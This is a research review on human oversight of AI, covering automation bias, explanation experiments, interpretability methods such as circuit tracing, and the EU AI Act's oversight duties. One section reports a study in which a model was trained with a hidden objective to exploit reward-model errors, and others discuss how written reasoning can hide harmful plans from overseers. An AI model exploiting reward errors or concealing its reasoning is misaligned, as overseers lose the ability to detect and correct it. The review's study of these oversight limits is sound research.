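*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations saved time and often made people more accurate, but they did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. A manager could reasonably introduce such explanations to improve results, but they would be a poor choice for someone whose job is to catch the model's mistakes.

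### Why an explanation might make people check less

One account is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, so they trust the system more without testing its reasons. This would make them accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. Another account is information overload, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed after finding that people who saw a model's coefficients did less to correct its price predictions for unusual apartments.

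Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of checking, though not always consciously. A simple version of the idea is that a person checks an output when

*q* × *v* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that checking will reveal a mistake, *v* is the value of correcting it and *c* is the cost of checking in time and effort. People can also ignore the model and do the task themselves, so an explanation is useful only if checking it takes less effort than that.

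On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations saved people little work. In a reading test, for instance, following an argument for the model's answer takes about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question.

The accounts overlap. An explanation that makes a model look competent lowers people's estimate of *q*, and a crowded screen raises *c*. Skitka's results fit the cost-benefit account fairly well. The aid was right most of the time, so checking the gauges seldom changed anything, and students who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. But this link between belief and errors is only a correlation, and Skitka did not vary the cost of checking.

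### Checking an AI's way out of a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort and benefits of checking an AI's suggestions in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of a maze's four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route through the maze as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

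In the first experiment, the mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A highlighted route made no difference to overreliance in the small mazes, which people could easily solve alone. The researchers had predicted that it would reduce overreliance in both the medium and the large mazes, but they found a reduction only in the large ones.

The second experiment replaced the highlighted route with a written one, such as "left, up, right, up", which contained the same information but took much more work to check. People who read the written route accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted one, and about as many as people who saw no route. This counts against the idea that merely having an explanation makes people trust a model. But the researchers had removed features known to affect trust, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", so the experiment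 did not fully test that idea.

In a third, exploratory experiment, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw these routes accepted a wrong exit.

The fourth experiment changed the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents. The AI was wrong in about one maze in five, so checking was worth at most about 0.2 cents per maze with the small reward and 10 cents with the large one. People accepted fewer wrong exits when the reward was larger. The fifth experiment measured how much money the explanations were worth to people, which was more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

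These experiments show that overreliance is not inevitable and that it varies with effort and reward. But they are unusually favourable to explanations, because a route through a wall proves that the suggested exit is wrong, and people can see this without outside knowledge. Easy checking prevents errors only if what people check reveals the error. A printed loan tree is also easy to check, but the clerk in the first section could not have learned about the car payments from it.

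### Telling a ship's navigator what the aid considers

Some explanations describe the rules or factors behind a recommendation. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied such explanations in a simulation where one ship had to avoid another. The rules of the sea usually require the navigator to turn right and pass behind the other ship. An aid recommended a direction and was right in 28 of the 32 situations that called for a turn. Sometimes it correctly recommended turning left, which went against the rule participants had just learned.

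In the first experiment, 72 psychology students learned that the aid considered three things: the distance between the ships, the delay to their own ship, and the rules. They did not learn how it combined them. The researchers compared their answers with those from an earlier experiment, in which the aid had ignored the rules:

| Share of advice that people followed | Earlier aid | Aid that considered the rules |
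|---|---|---|
| Correct advice to turn | 66% | 72% |
| Correct advice to turn left | 48% | 61% |
| Wrong advice | 85% | 68% |

People followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, so their judgment seems to have improved. Their ships also passed at safer distances. The students may have accepted left turns more readily because they knew the aid had taken the rule into account and still advised against following it.

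This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment had no control group of its own, and the aid's algorithm had changed along with the instructions. People may have preferred an aid that followed the rules. Each person also saw only four pieces of wrong advice. The paper's introduction gives different figures for the earlier experiment, 71% overall and 63% for left turns. Compliance would have barely risen from those figures, though they may cover a different set of trials.

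The second experiment did have a control group. All 56 students knew the three factors, and about half of them also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. The confidence ratings made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice. Those who saw the ratings followed 76% of correct advice and 61% of wrong advice, compared with 75% and 51% for those who did not.

The confidence ratings may have been too similar to be useful, since they ranged only from 65% to 80% while the aid's accuracy ranged from about 59% in the hardest situations to 100% in the easiest. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) also found that confidence information did not make people more accurate, while greater transparency about the aid's advice helped them tell right advice from wrong. People who know what information an aid uses can at least compare it with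 the situation in front of them, whereas a confidence rating gives them a reason to be careful but doesn't show them what to check.

### Heat maps and feature scores

Heat maps for images and feature scores for tables show which parts of the input mattered most, but neither gives a rule a person could apply.

The most encouraging recent result for this kind of explanation comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times: alone, with an AI's assessment, and with the assessment plus a heat map. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's assessments by one category, making them wrong but believable.

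| When the radiologist saw the AI's assessment | Errors without heat map | Errors with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36%) | 32 of 180 (18%) |
| After a first decision | 61 of 180 (34%) | 31 of 180 (17%) |

Heat maps roughly halved the errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the least experienced readers improved most, with their error rate falling from 42% to 20% when they saw the AI's assessment first. Even the most experienced readers still accepted about one in six of the altered assessments.

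Several features of the study could exaggerate the benefit. The radiologists used the heat maps in the last of three rounds, after they had read every examination twice and worked with the AI once. At least a month passed between rounds, which makes individual images harder to remember but does not erase what the radiologists had learned about the AI. The researchers also created the AI's mistakes by hand, by altering its assessments. If the heat maps still matched the original assessments, they could have conflicted with the altered ones in a way that would not happen with a real mistake. Six readers are also too few to show how radiologists in general would respond.

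Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). In their online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half of them also saw feature scores from SHAP, the tool that the data scientists in Kaur's study had used. The researchers set the AI to be right only half the time.

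Consulting the AI did more harm than good, since people switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 1.0 times on average and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The researchers used a statistical model to trace how explanations might contribute. People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes went with more switches to wrong answers. But once the model accounted for these attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches.

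This supports the competence account, and adds the possibility that people check less when they feel that the decision is partly the AI's. But the researchers measured these attitudes in a survey after the task, so someone who had followed the AI several times might have called it competent to justify doing so. The study gives a plausible reason why explanations could mislead people, but little evidence that these explanations did, because the correlation between seeing them and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which is not statistically significant with 200 people.

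### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a paragraph defending almost any recommendation. The paragraph doesn't record how the model arrived at its answer, and it can sound just as convincing when the answer is wrong. A reader can check the facts it mentions, but can't use it to trace how the model reached its output, as they could with a rule set or a decision tree.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations on 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 patients, students chose medicines from five options. They gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, and gave a final answer. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the students in an earlier test without its help.

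Adding the model's reasons raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the recommendation was right, and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The overall effect was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points.

If the two effects stayed the same size, the reasons would do more harm than good with a model that was right less than 44% of the time. A model with high average accuracy may still fall below that level on the cases an overseer sees, because those are often the difficult ones.

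The harm fell mainly on students who knew a lot and were suitably unsure of themselves, the ones an overseer would most want to recruit. They lost 12.4 points when the model was wrong. Students who knew little but felt certain gained most overall. When the model recommended one medicine at 70% and another at 30%, its explanations did more harm in wrong cases (6.6 points) than when it named only one medicine (3.1 points). Khanna and colleagues think that a fluent explanation persuaded students to ignore the stated uncertainty.

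In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington report an experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with social benefits. Seventy-two experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 entries to a real contest on health equity. Depending on the condition, they worked alone, saw pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or saw the recommendations with written reasons.

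Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry with either kind of AI help. The written reasons made no difference when the recommendation was based on objective criteria, which concern facts people can look up in the application. On subjective criteria, which depend on opinion, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Experts were as susceptible as the other screeners.

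The difference between the two kinds of criteria fits the cost-benefit account. A claim that an idea lacks originality is harder to check than a claim about a missing document, so people have more reason to accept it without checking. Mouse-tracking data also showed that when the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on its advice overrode it more often, particularly if it came with reasons. Clicking may have helped them find mistakes, or screeners who already had doubts may have clicked more.

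A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that people screened better with either kind of AI help than alone. People followed the AI's recommendations more often when it gave written reasons, but their screening did not improve further. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a still later version, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The versions therefore differ on whether explained advice is better than none, but none of them found that adding reasons improved the screening.

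### Do long experiments make people careless?

Participants in these experiments often judge dozens of cases in a row for a small payment. They may tire and agree with the AI to finish sooner, so the experiments may exaggerate overreliance among people who use an AI only occasionally.

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 participants to work out the occupations of 50 people from short biographies. An AI suggested an occupation for each person and made one mistake in every block of five. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while the others did five at a time, with at least an hour between sessions.

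Among people who did the whole task in one session, the estimated rate of overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10, as we would expect if the objection were right. But splitting the task into short sessions did not reduce overreliance, and in one analysis people in the short sessions relied on the AI more. They also complained about having so many sessions, so the breaks may not have refreshed them. With only 47 people in four groups, the experiment is too small to settle the question.

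Even if long series do cause overreliance, the results would still be relevant to oversight. A clerk who approves loan recommendations all day is in much the same position as someone who has judged 40 biographies without a break, and sees far more than 50 cases. The results would apply less to a doctor who consults an AI about one puzzling patient a week.

### Deciding first, forced reflection and other remedies

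Having people decide for themselves before they see a model's output is a common suggestion. It seemed to help in the apartment experiments, but the newer results are less encouraging. Khanna's students all answered first, and the model's reasons still misled them. Matschak's participants also judged each car before seeing the AI's answer, but often abandoned a correct judgment. In the mammography study without heat maps, radiologists made almost as many errors when they decided first (34%) as when they saw the AI's assessment first (36%).

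Deciding first also takes as long as doing the whole task without help. It may still be worthwhile because it leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the model's answer. A supervisor needs that record to see when people change their minds and whether they are right to do so.

Cognitive forcing is a broader name for measures that make people stop and think, such as a delay before the AI's explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such measures made people accept fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer right ones. Suppose a delay makes the loan clerk accept 20 percentage points less of the wrong advice and 10 points less of the right advice. If the model is right 80% of the time, the clerk would catch more of its mistakes, but the share of right decisions would fall by 4 points. A lender might accept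 that drop if wrong approvals were very expensive. Participants also liked and trusted the system least in the conditions where they performed best, so a workplace that chose its software by user satisfaction might remove the delay.

Telling people to check an aid's instructions has not reliably reduced their errors. Skitka's second experiment had 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Some were told that they must verify the aid's instructions, and half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, and neither did having a second person help watch the screen. Teaching people about automation bias worked better. Students who learned about omission and commission errors made an average of 2.6 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.8 after normal training. They still missed just as many events that the aid did not announce, perhaps because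 avoiding an omission error requires watching everything constantly rather than checking one instruction, which is enough to avoid a commission error.

Making people responsible for the outcome might give them more reason to check. Matschak and colleagues suggest a message telling users that the final decision is theirs, but they did not test it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make airline pilots feel more accountable during simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing signs that would have justified their decisions but were not there, so asking people afterwards whether they checked is unreliable.

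Khanna and colleagues propose showing reasons selectively, for instance only when the model's confidence is high or when the user is likely to need correcting. They calculated from their data that this would work better than always showing reasons, but did not test it on new participants. Selective display would require a model whose confidence reliably falls when it is wrong, or an employer willing to decide which staff may read the explanations.

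The blue line in the maze experiment eliminated overreliance because it showed people exactly where the AI went wrong. But a program that can detect when a route crosses a wall can reject the route without a person. Human oversight matters most for mistakes that no program has marked, and for those the explanation has to help people find the mistake themselves.

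## Neural networks and language models: what people can predict and check

A neural network's weights are the numbers it multiplies by in each layer. A language model is a very large neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some companies publish all of their language models' weights, but nobody can work out an answer from them by hand.

A language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce each token. Gemma 2 2B, which researchers often use because it is small, has more than two billion weights, so each token requires at least four billion operations. A person doing one operation per second would need over 120 years to produce one token, and would make about 4,000 mistakes even at a rate of one per million operations. Slack's participants scored close to chance even when they had to predict how a tiny network would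 respond to a changed input.

People couldn't work through a language model's calculation even if most of it were left out. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, searched for the part of a model's calculation that best reproduces its output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to recover the most likely next tokens. But 1% of Gemma's calculation would still be 40 million operations. People also can't interpret the weights one at a time, as they would coefficients, because the same weight in an ordinary network can take part in many processes and contribute differently to each (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026).

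People therefore instead read an explanation of a single output, the model's own account of its answer, or a diagram of part of the calculation.

### Explanations of single outputs

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiment designed to isolate what such explanations add to people's predictions. One of their two networks classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000. Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions.

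In the forward-simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the network's output and an altered input, and predicted the output for the altered input with and without an explanation of the original output. The network was wrong in half the cases, so students could not do well just by judging the review or the person correctly.

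The experiment compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a small weighted sum that approximates the network around one input. Anchor gives conditions under which the output will probably stay the same. The third method shows a similar example, called a prototype. The fourth shows a series of edits that changes the output, and the fifth combines the other four.

Only two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. The combined explanations received some of the highest ratings from students but produced no clear gain, and students' ratings of an explanation generally did not predict whether they would answer correctly. The two positive results are also fragile, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one would look significant at the usual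 5% threshold even if no explanation helped.

One of the failures shows why an accurate explanation can be useless for predicting how the output will change. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the presence of "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The altered sentence began "A teary film", so the condition no longer applied and students could not use it to predict that the output would become negative.

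Hase and Bansal used real networks, so they could not control how accurately each explanation described the network. Baer, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) by simulating the AI. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines, each with a peak or a valley hidden among random ups and downs. The simulated AI put lines with the peak in class A and lines with the valley in class B. A heat map highlighted the part of the line that supposedly determined the class, but participants had to work out for themselves that the class depended on peaks and valleys.

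The researchers varied how much of the highlighted area covered the real peak or valley, a share they call the explanation's correctness. This differs from a surrogate's fidelity, which measures how often the surrogate's outputs match the model's. After practicing on 20 lines with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more without feedback, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

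| Correctness of the heat map | Average accuracy | Could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy was significantly lower at 70% correctness than at 85% or 100%. Lowering correctness below 70% made little further difference, since people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the experiment does not show whether a small loss of correctness matters.

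Of the 51 people shown fully correct heat maps, 23 scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. People also judged their own understanding poorly. With fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness, 40% still agreed, although nobody scored above 75%.

The experiment had no group without heat maps, so we can't tell whether a bad heat map is worse than none. It also made heat maps less correct in only one way, by moving the highlight sideways. Real explanation methods may fail differently, and real networks usually follow more complicated rules than this network did. The failures with perfect heat maps are therefore the more worrying result for oversight, because those participants had better explanations and a simpler rule than most overseers will get.

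### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary English, which people find much easier to read than a heat map. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether 28 volunteers could use such explanations to predict the answers of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Volunteers saw a yes-or-no question (e.g. whether a cheetah could outrun a car), GPT-4's answer, and a follow-up question (e.g. whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car). They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

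Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth call the gain in accuracy modest. For an overseer, the bigger effect is the rise in confidence, which the small gain in accuracy hardly justifies. The explanations always came second, so some of the gain may come from seeing the question again.

The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up question. They helped less when the follow-up changed something they had not mentioned. When a follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, people scored 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Persuasive details could also mislead people. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would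 call police work dangerous.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report better results, but with language models doing the predicting. They asked 18 models to make 7,000 judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer about a similar case that differed in one or two facts. The study measures how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

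gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. By topic, it was highest for questions about diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%).

Roughly nine tenths of this benefit came from reading a sensible argument for the answer, even if a different model wrote it. When the researchers replaced an explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The difference is evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

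For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors made wrong predictions. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 answered that it should go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 answered that the car should swerve. Both answers spare the women, which the stated principle does not explain. Someone who read only the first explanation would have no reason to suspect this pattern.

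Mayne and colleagues also point out that their models had no clear incentive to hide anything, so an overseer who suspects a model of deception can't assume that its explanations would be equally informative.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers hope overseers can read it and spot trouble before the model acts. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in this reasoning affect later ones.

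One study used simple arithmetic problems that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved correctly. For each sentence of the reasoning, the researchers deleted an earlier sentence, kept everything else the same and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. In each, they had to pick which of four earlier sentences a marked sentence depended on. They also saw how the marked sentence would begin after the deletion.

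Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody reached 50%. Technical training, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference to accuracy. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right about 40% of the time.

One problem is about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters". Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made a difference, because the model then began a different sort of sentence. Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the distance made no difference, even though it is the natural guess, because the original problem also gave the distance.

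In this example, people failed to identify what caused the next sentence, but they could still have checked the arithmetic or noticed a plan to do something harmful. An overseer can find suspicious statements in written reasoning without knowing exactly how each one affects the rest. The failure is a problem when an overseer wants to explain why the model reached its answer, or assumes that a sentence is harmless because it looks like filler.

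Written reasoning is also useful for checking a model only if the model needs to write it. If a model can work out a harmful plan without writing it down, even a perfect reader won't find it in the text.

### Circuits: diagrams of part of the calculation

A circuit is a small part of a network that produces one kind of behaviour. If researchers can find and draw it, a person might be able to follow the diagram as they would a decision tree.

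Training a language model with most of its weights forced to zero can make its circuits smaller, because far fewer connections remain to trace. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests this on a set of simple tasks. For each task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predict text equally well. Deleting a circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance, which is good evidence that the circuit contained the parts the model uses for the task.

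OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), gives an example from a model that completes Python code. The model has to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end. Anyone who understands these steps can predict which mark the model will produce.

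*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* takes this further, finding that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. But the OpenAI researchers had not managed to scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable, and even Gemma 2 2B has many times more. Sparse models are currently useful for studying simple behaviours, but an organisation that wants to oversee a leading model has to work with an ordinary one.

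Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) presents a method for ordinary models. Researchers train a more readable "replacement model" to imitate parts of the original. For a given prompt, they trace which of the replacement's features influenced which others and draw the result as an attribution graph. As a surrogate, the replacement can differ from the original. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly says the graphs only "partially" reveal the model's steps.

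The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. If each attempt takes three hours and a quarter of attempts succeed, an overseer needs an average of 12 hours for each prompt they understand. That could be worthwhile for investigating a serious incident, but it is far too slow for checking thousands of answers a day.

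Understanding how a model handles one prompt may not be enough to predict how it handles the next. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined the well-studied task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The study traced a circuit for each prompt in three models and found that no single circuit accounts for the task, since the circuit changes with the structure of the sentence. The circuits fall into a small number of groups, so an overseer might need several diagrams for this skill, but not a new one for every sentence.

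Researchers usually test circuits by changing or deleting parts of the network. No published experiment seems to have given circuits to outside readers and measured how well they predicted the model's answers or caught its errors. A circuit's simplicity alone doesn't show that readers could do either, since people struggled to calculate even short weighted sums, and a diagram's labels may take as much effort to learn as the newly defined concepts in a rule set.

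### Looking for a hidden objective

An overseer who can't predict a model's individual answers may still be able to find out its general goal. Researchers at Anthropic tested this with human auditors in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to have a hidden goal. They first taught it about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that it had only been taught about.

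Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective through a mix of studying features inside the network, getting the model to behave in revealing ways and searching the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

This is one of the more encouraging results for human oversight of a language model. It resembles the email sorter more than the robot specifications because the teams could gather evidence, test a suspicion and look again. But the training data contained documents describing the errors, so the game does not show how far the teams would have got by studying the network alone. The teams were also skilled researchers who had been told to look for a problem, and the game involved only one model.

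### Decision trees planted in language models

Expert teams are expensive, so researchers would like programs to do some of this work. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, built a test with a program as the auditor and no human participants. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten facts. Each copy learned a decision tree with one to four checks on every path, so the researchers knew the correct rule exactly.

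The auditor received ten inputs with the model's answers and, in most versions, the output of one tool for studying the network. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that fitted this evidence, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The table gives the share of the model's answers that the auditor predicted correctly when the model had not been trained to explain itself. Relevance patching is a tool that estimates how much each fact contributed to an answer.

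| Path depth of the hidden tree | Ten examples only | Examples and relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% |

At depth 4, the auditor did little better than always giving the more common answer, which could be right up to about 60% of the time. Most people could easily follow a decision tree of that size on paper, but the auditor had to infer the tree from only ten examples. A full tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, so at least six of them had no example. Even a program that searched only for decision trees consistent with the examples scored 58.2%.

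Relevance patching was better at showing which facts mattered than at producing correct predictions, because the auditor still had to work out the thresholds and how the tests combined. Several other tools, including circuit tracing, gave no reliable benefit. According to the researchers, these tools mostly detected which facts were in the input, whether or not the model's decision depended on them.

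Some copies had also learned to explain their decisions. When the explanations were true, reading them raised an auditor's score to 81.8%, from 73.0% with examples alone. When the researchers had trained a copy to cite facts its rule didn't use, reading its explanations lowered the score from 75.0% to 73.1%. An auditor can't tell from a single explanation which kind of copy gave it.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. If *I* is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer, beyond the examples and the explanation, then

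gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* ÷ 2),

where both accuracies are the best that anyone could achieve with the evidence. With *I* measured in nats, a standard unit of information, a tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. A true and complete explanation leaves little information for a tool to add. Tools that look inside a network are therefore most useful when its explanations are missing or false, and those are the cases in which most of the tools in Pando failed.

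### When a program takes the reader's place

Researchers also use language models as cheap substitutes for people in simulation experiments. They give the language model an explanation and have it predict the output of the model under study. They treat accurate predictions as a sign that the explanation would help a person.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that these substitutes can succeed without using the explanation. In one of their tasks, a network guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. The test cases contained equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so a substitute that always named the true occupation would match the network half the time. Some substitutes scored above 70% on several datasets when they had seen neither explanations nor examples of the network's outputs. To reach 70%, they had to match at least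 40% of the network's mistakes as well as everything it got right:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%.

The substitutes apparently tended to have trouble with the same cases as the network. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions, and very different explanations led to similar scores. Instructing the substitutes to imitate the network generally made them worse.

An earlier remedy replaced the occupations with labels such as "Class 1" so that the substitutes could not simply name the occupation. Poché and colleagues then gave the substitutes an explanation that revealed only which occupation each label stood for. This explanation scored higher than every real explanation method, although it contained nothing about how the network makes decisions.

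The predicting models in this study had at most about 15 billion weights and did not write out reasoning, so stronger models might use explanations better. Mayne's results are also less open to this objection, because they compare each predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation, and knowledge the predictor already had counts equally in both conditions. But explanations that help a model predict may not help a person. In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-4's explanations raised human accuracy by 2 percentage points. Averaged across the three models whose explanations the study tested, one predicting model gained about 31 points and a stronger one about 15. The predicting models could decline to guess when they had too little information, which may have exaggerated their gains. On the questions that people had answered, a predicting model made the same prediction as the person only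 about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Simulated users can work better when researchers specify how those users reason. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, the simulated users had explicit limits on how much information they could handle. The simulations correctly predicted which kinds of explanation would help real people with three tasks. Researchers could use them to choose a few promising explanations before paying for an experiment with people. However, the simulated users' decisions most closely matched those of the best-performing participants, so the simulations may overestimate how well an ordinary user would do.

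## What oversight law asks of people, and whether they can do it

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, including systems that nobody could simulate. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it would cover the lender's forest of 100 trees. Annex I concerns AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

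### Five duties, and how much simulation they need

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must let overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares these with the tasks in the first section. This comparison is an interpretation, because the Act does not mention simulation.

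| What overseers must be able to do | Closest task | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Noticing an error | Knowledge of where it fails |
| Stay aware of automation bias | None directly | Knowledge of their own habits |
| Interpret the output correctly | Sometimes verification | Knowledge of what the output means, and sometimes simulation |
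| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Overriding | Knowledge of the case and of where the system fails |
| Interrupt the system, for example with a stop button | Overriding the whole system | A safe way to stop it, and signs that it is failing |

No duty plainly requires an overseer to predict an individual output. Watching for "unexpected performance" takes some idea of what to expect, but a rough one may be enough. A clerk who knows that the forest usually rejects one applicant in five can notice when it starts rejecting half of them, without tracing its trees. Interpreting an output mostly means knowing what it stands for, such as whether a score of 70 is a probability or a rank. A clerk does need to simulate the model to confirm that the software calculated a score correctly (verification), or to tell an applicant whether lower debts would have led to approval (predicting a change).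 Article 14 does not expressly require either task.

Overseers need to know where the system fails, and the rules on the European Commission's *Article 13* page require providers to help. Their instructions must state the system's accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. A provider that knew the lender's forest was usually wrong about applicants with no debts would have to tell the lender. Article 13 also requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent", but only so that the organisations using them can interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. Providers don't have to print the model's rules or coefficients.

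The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, chooses the overseers, who must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases a clerk must handle in an hour. Awareness may not be enough, since teaching people about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's cockpit experiments.

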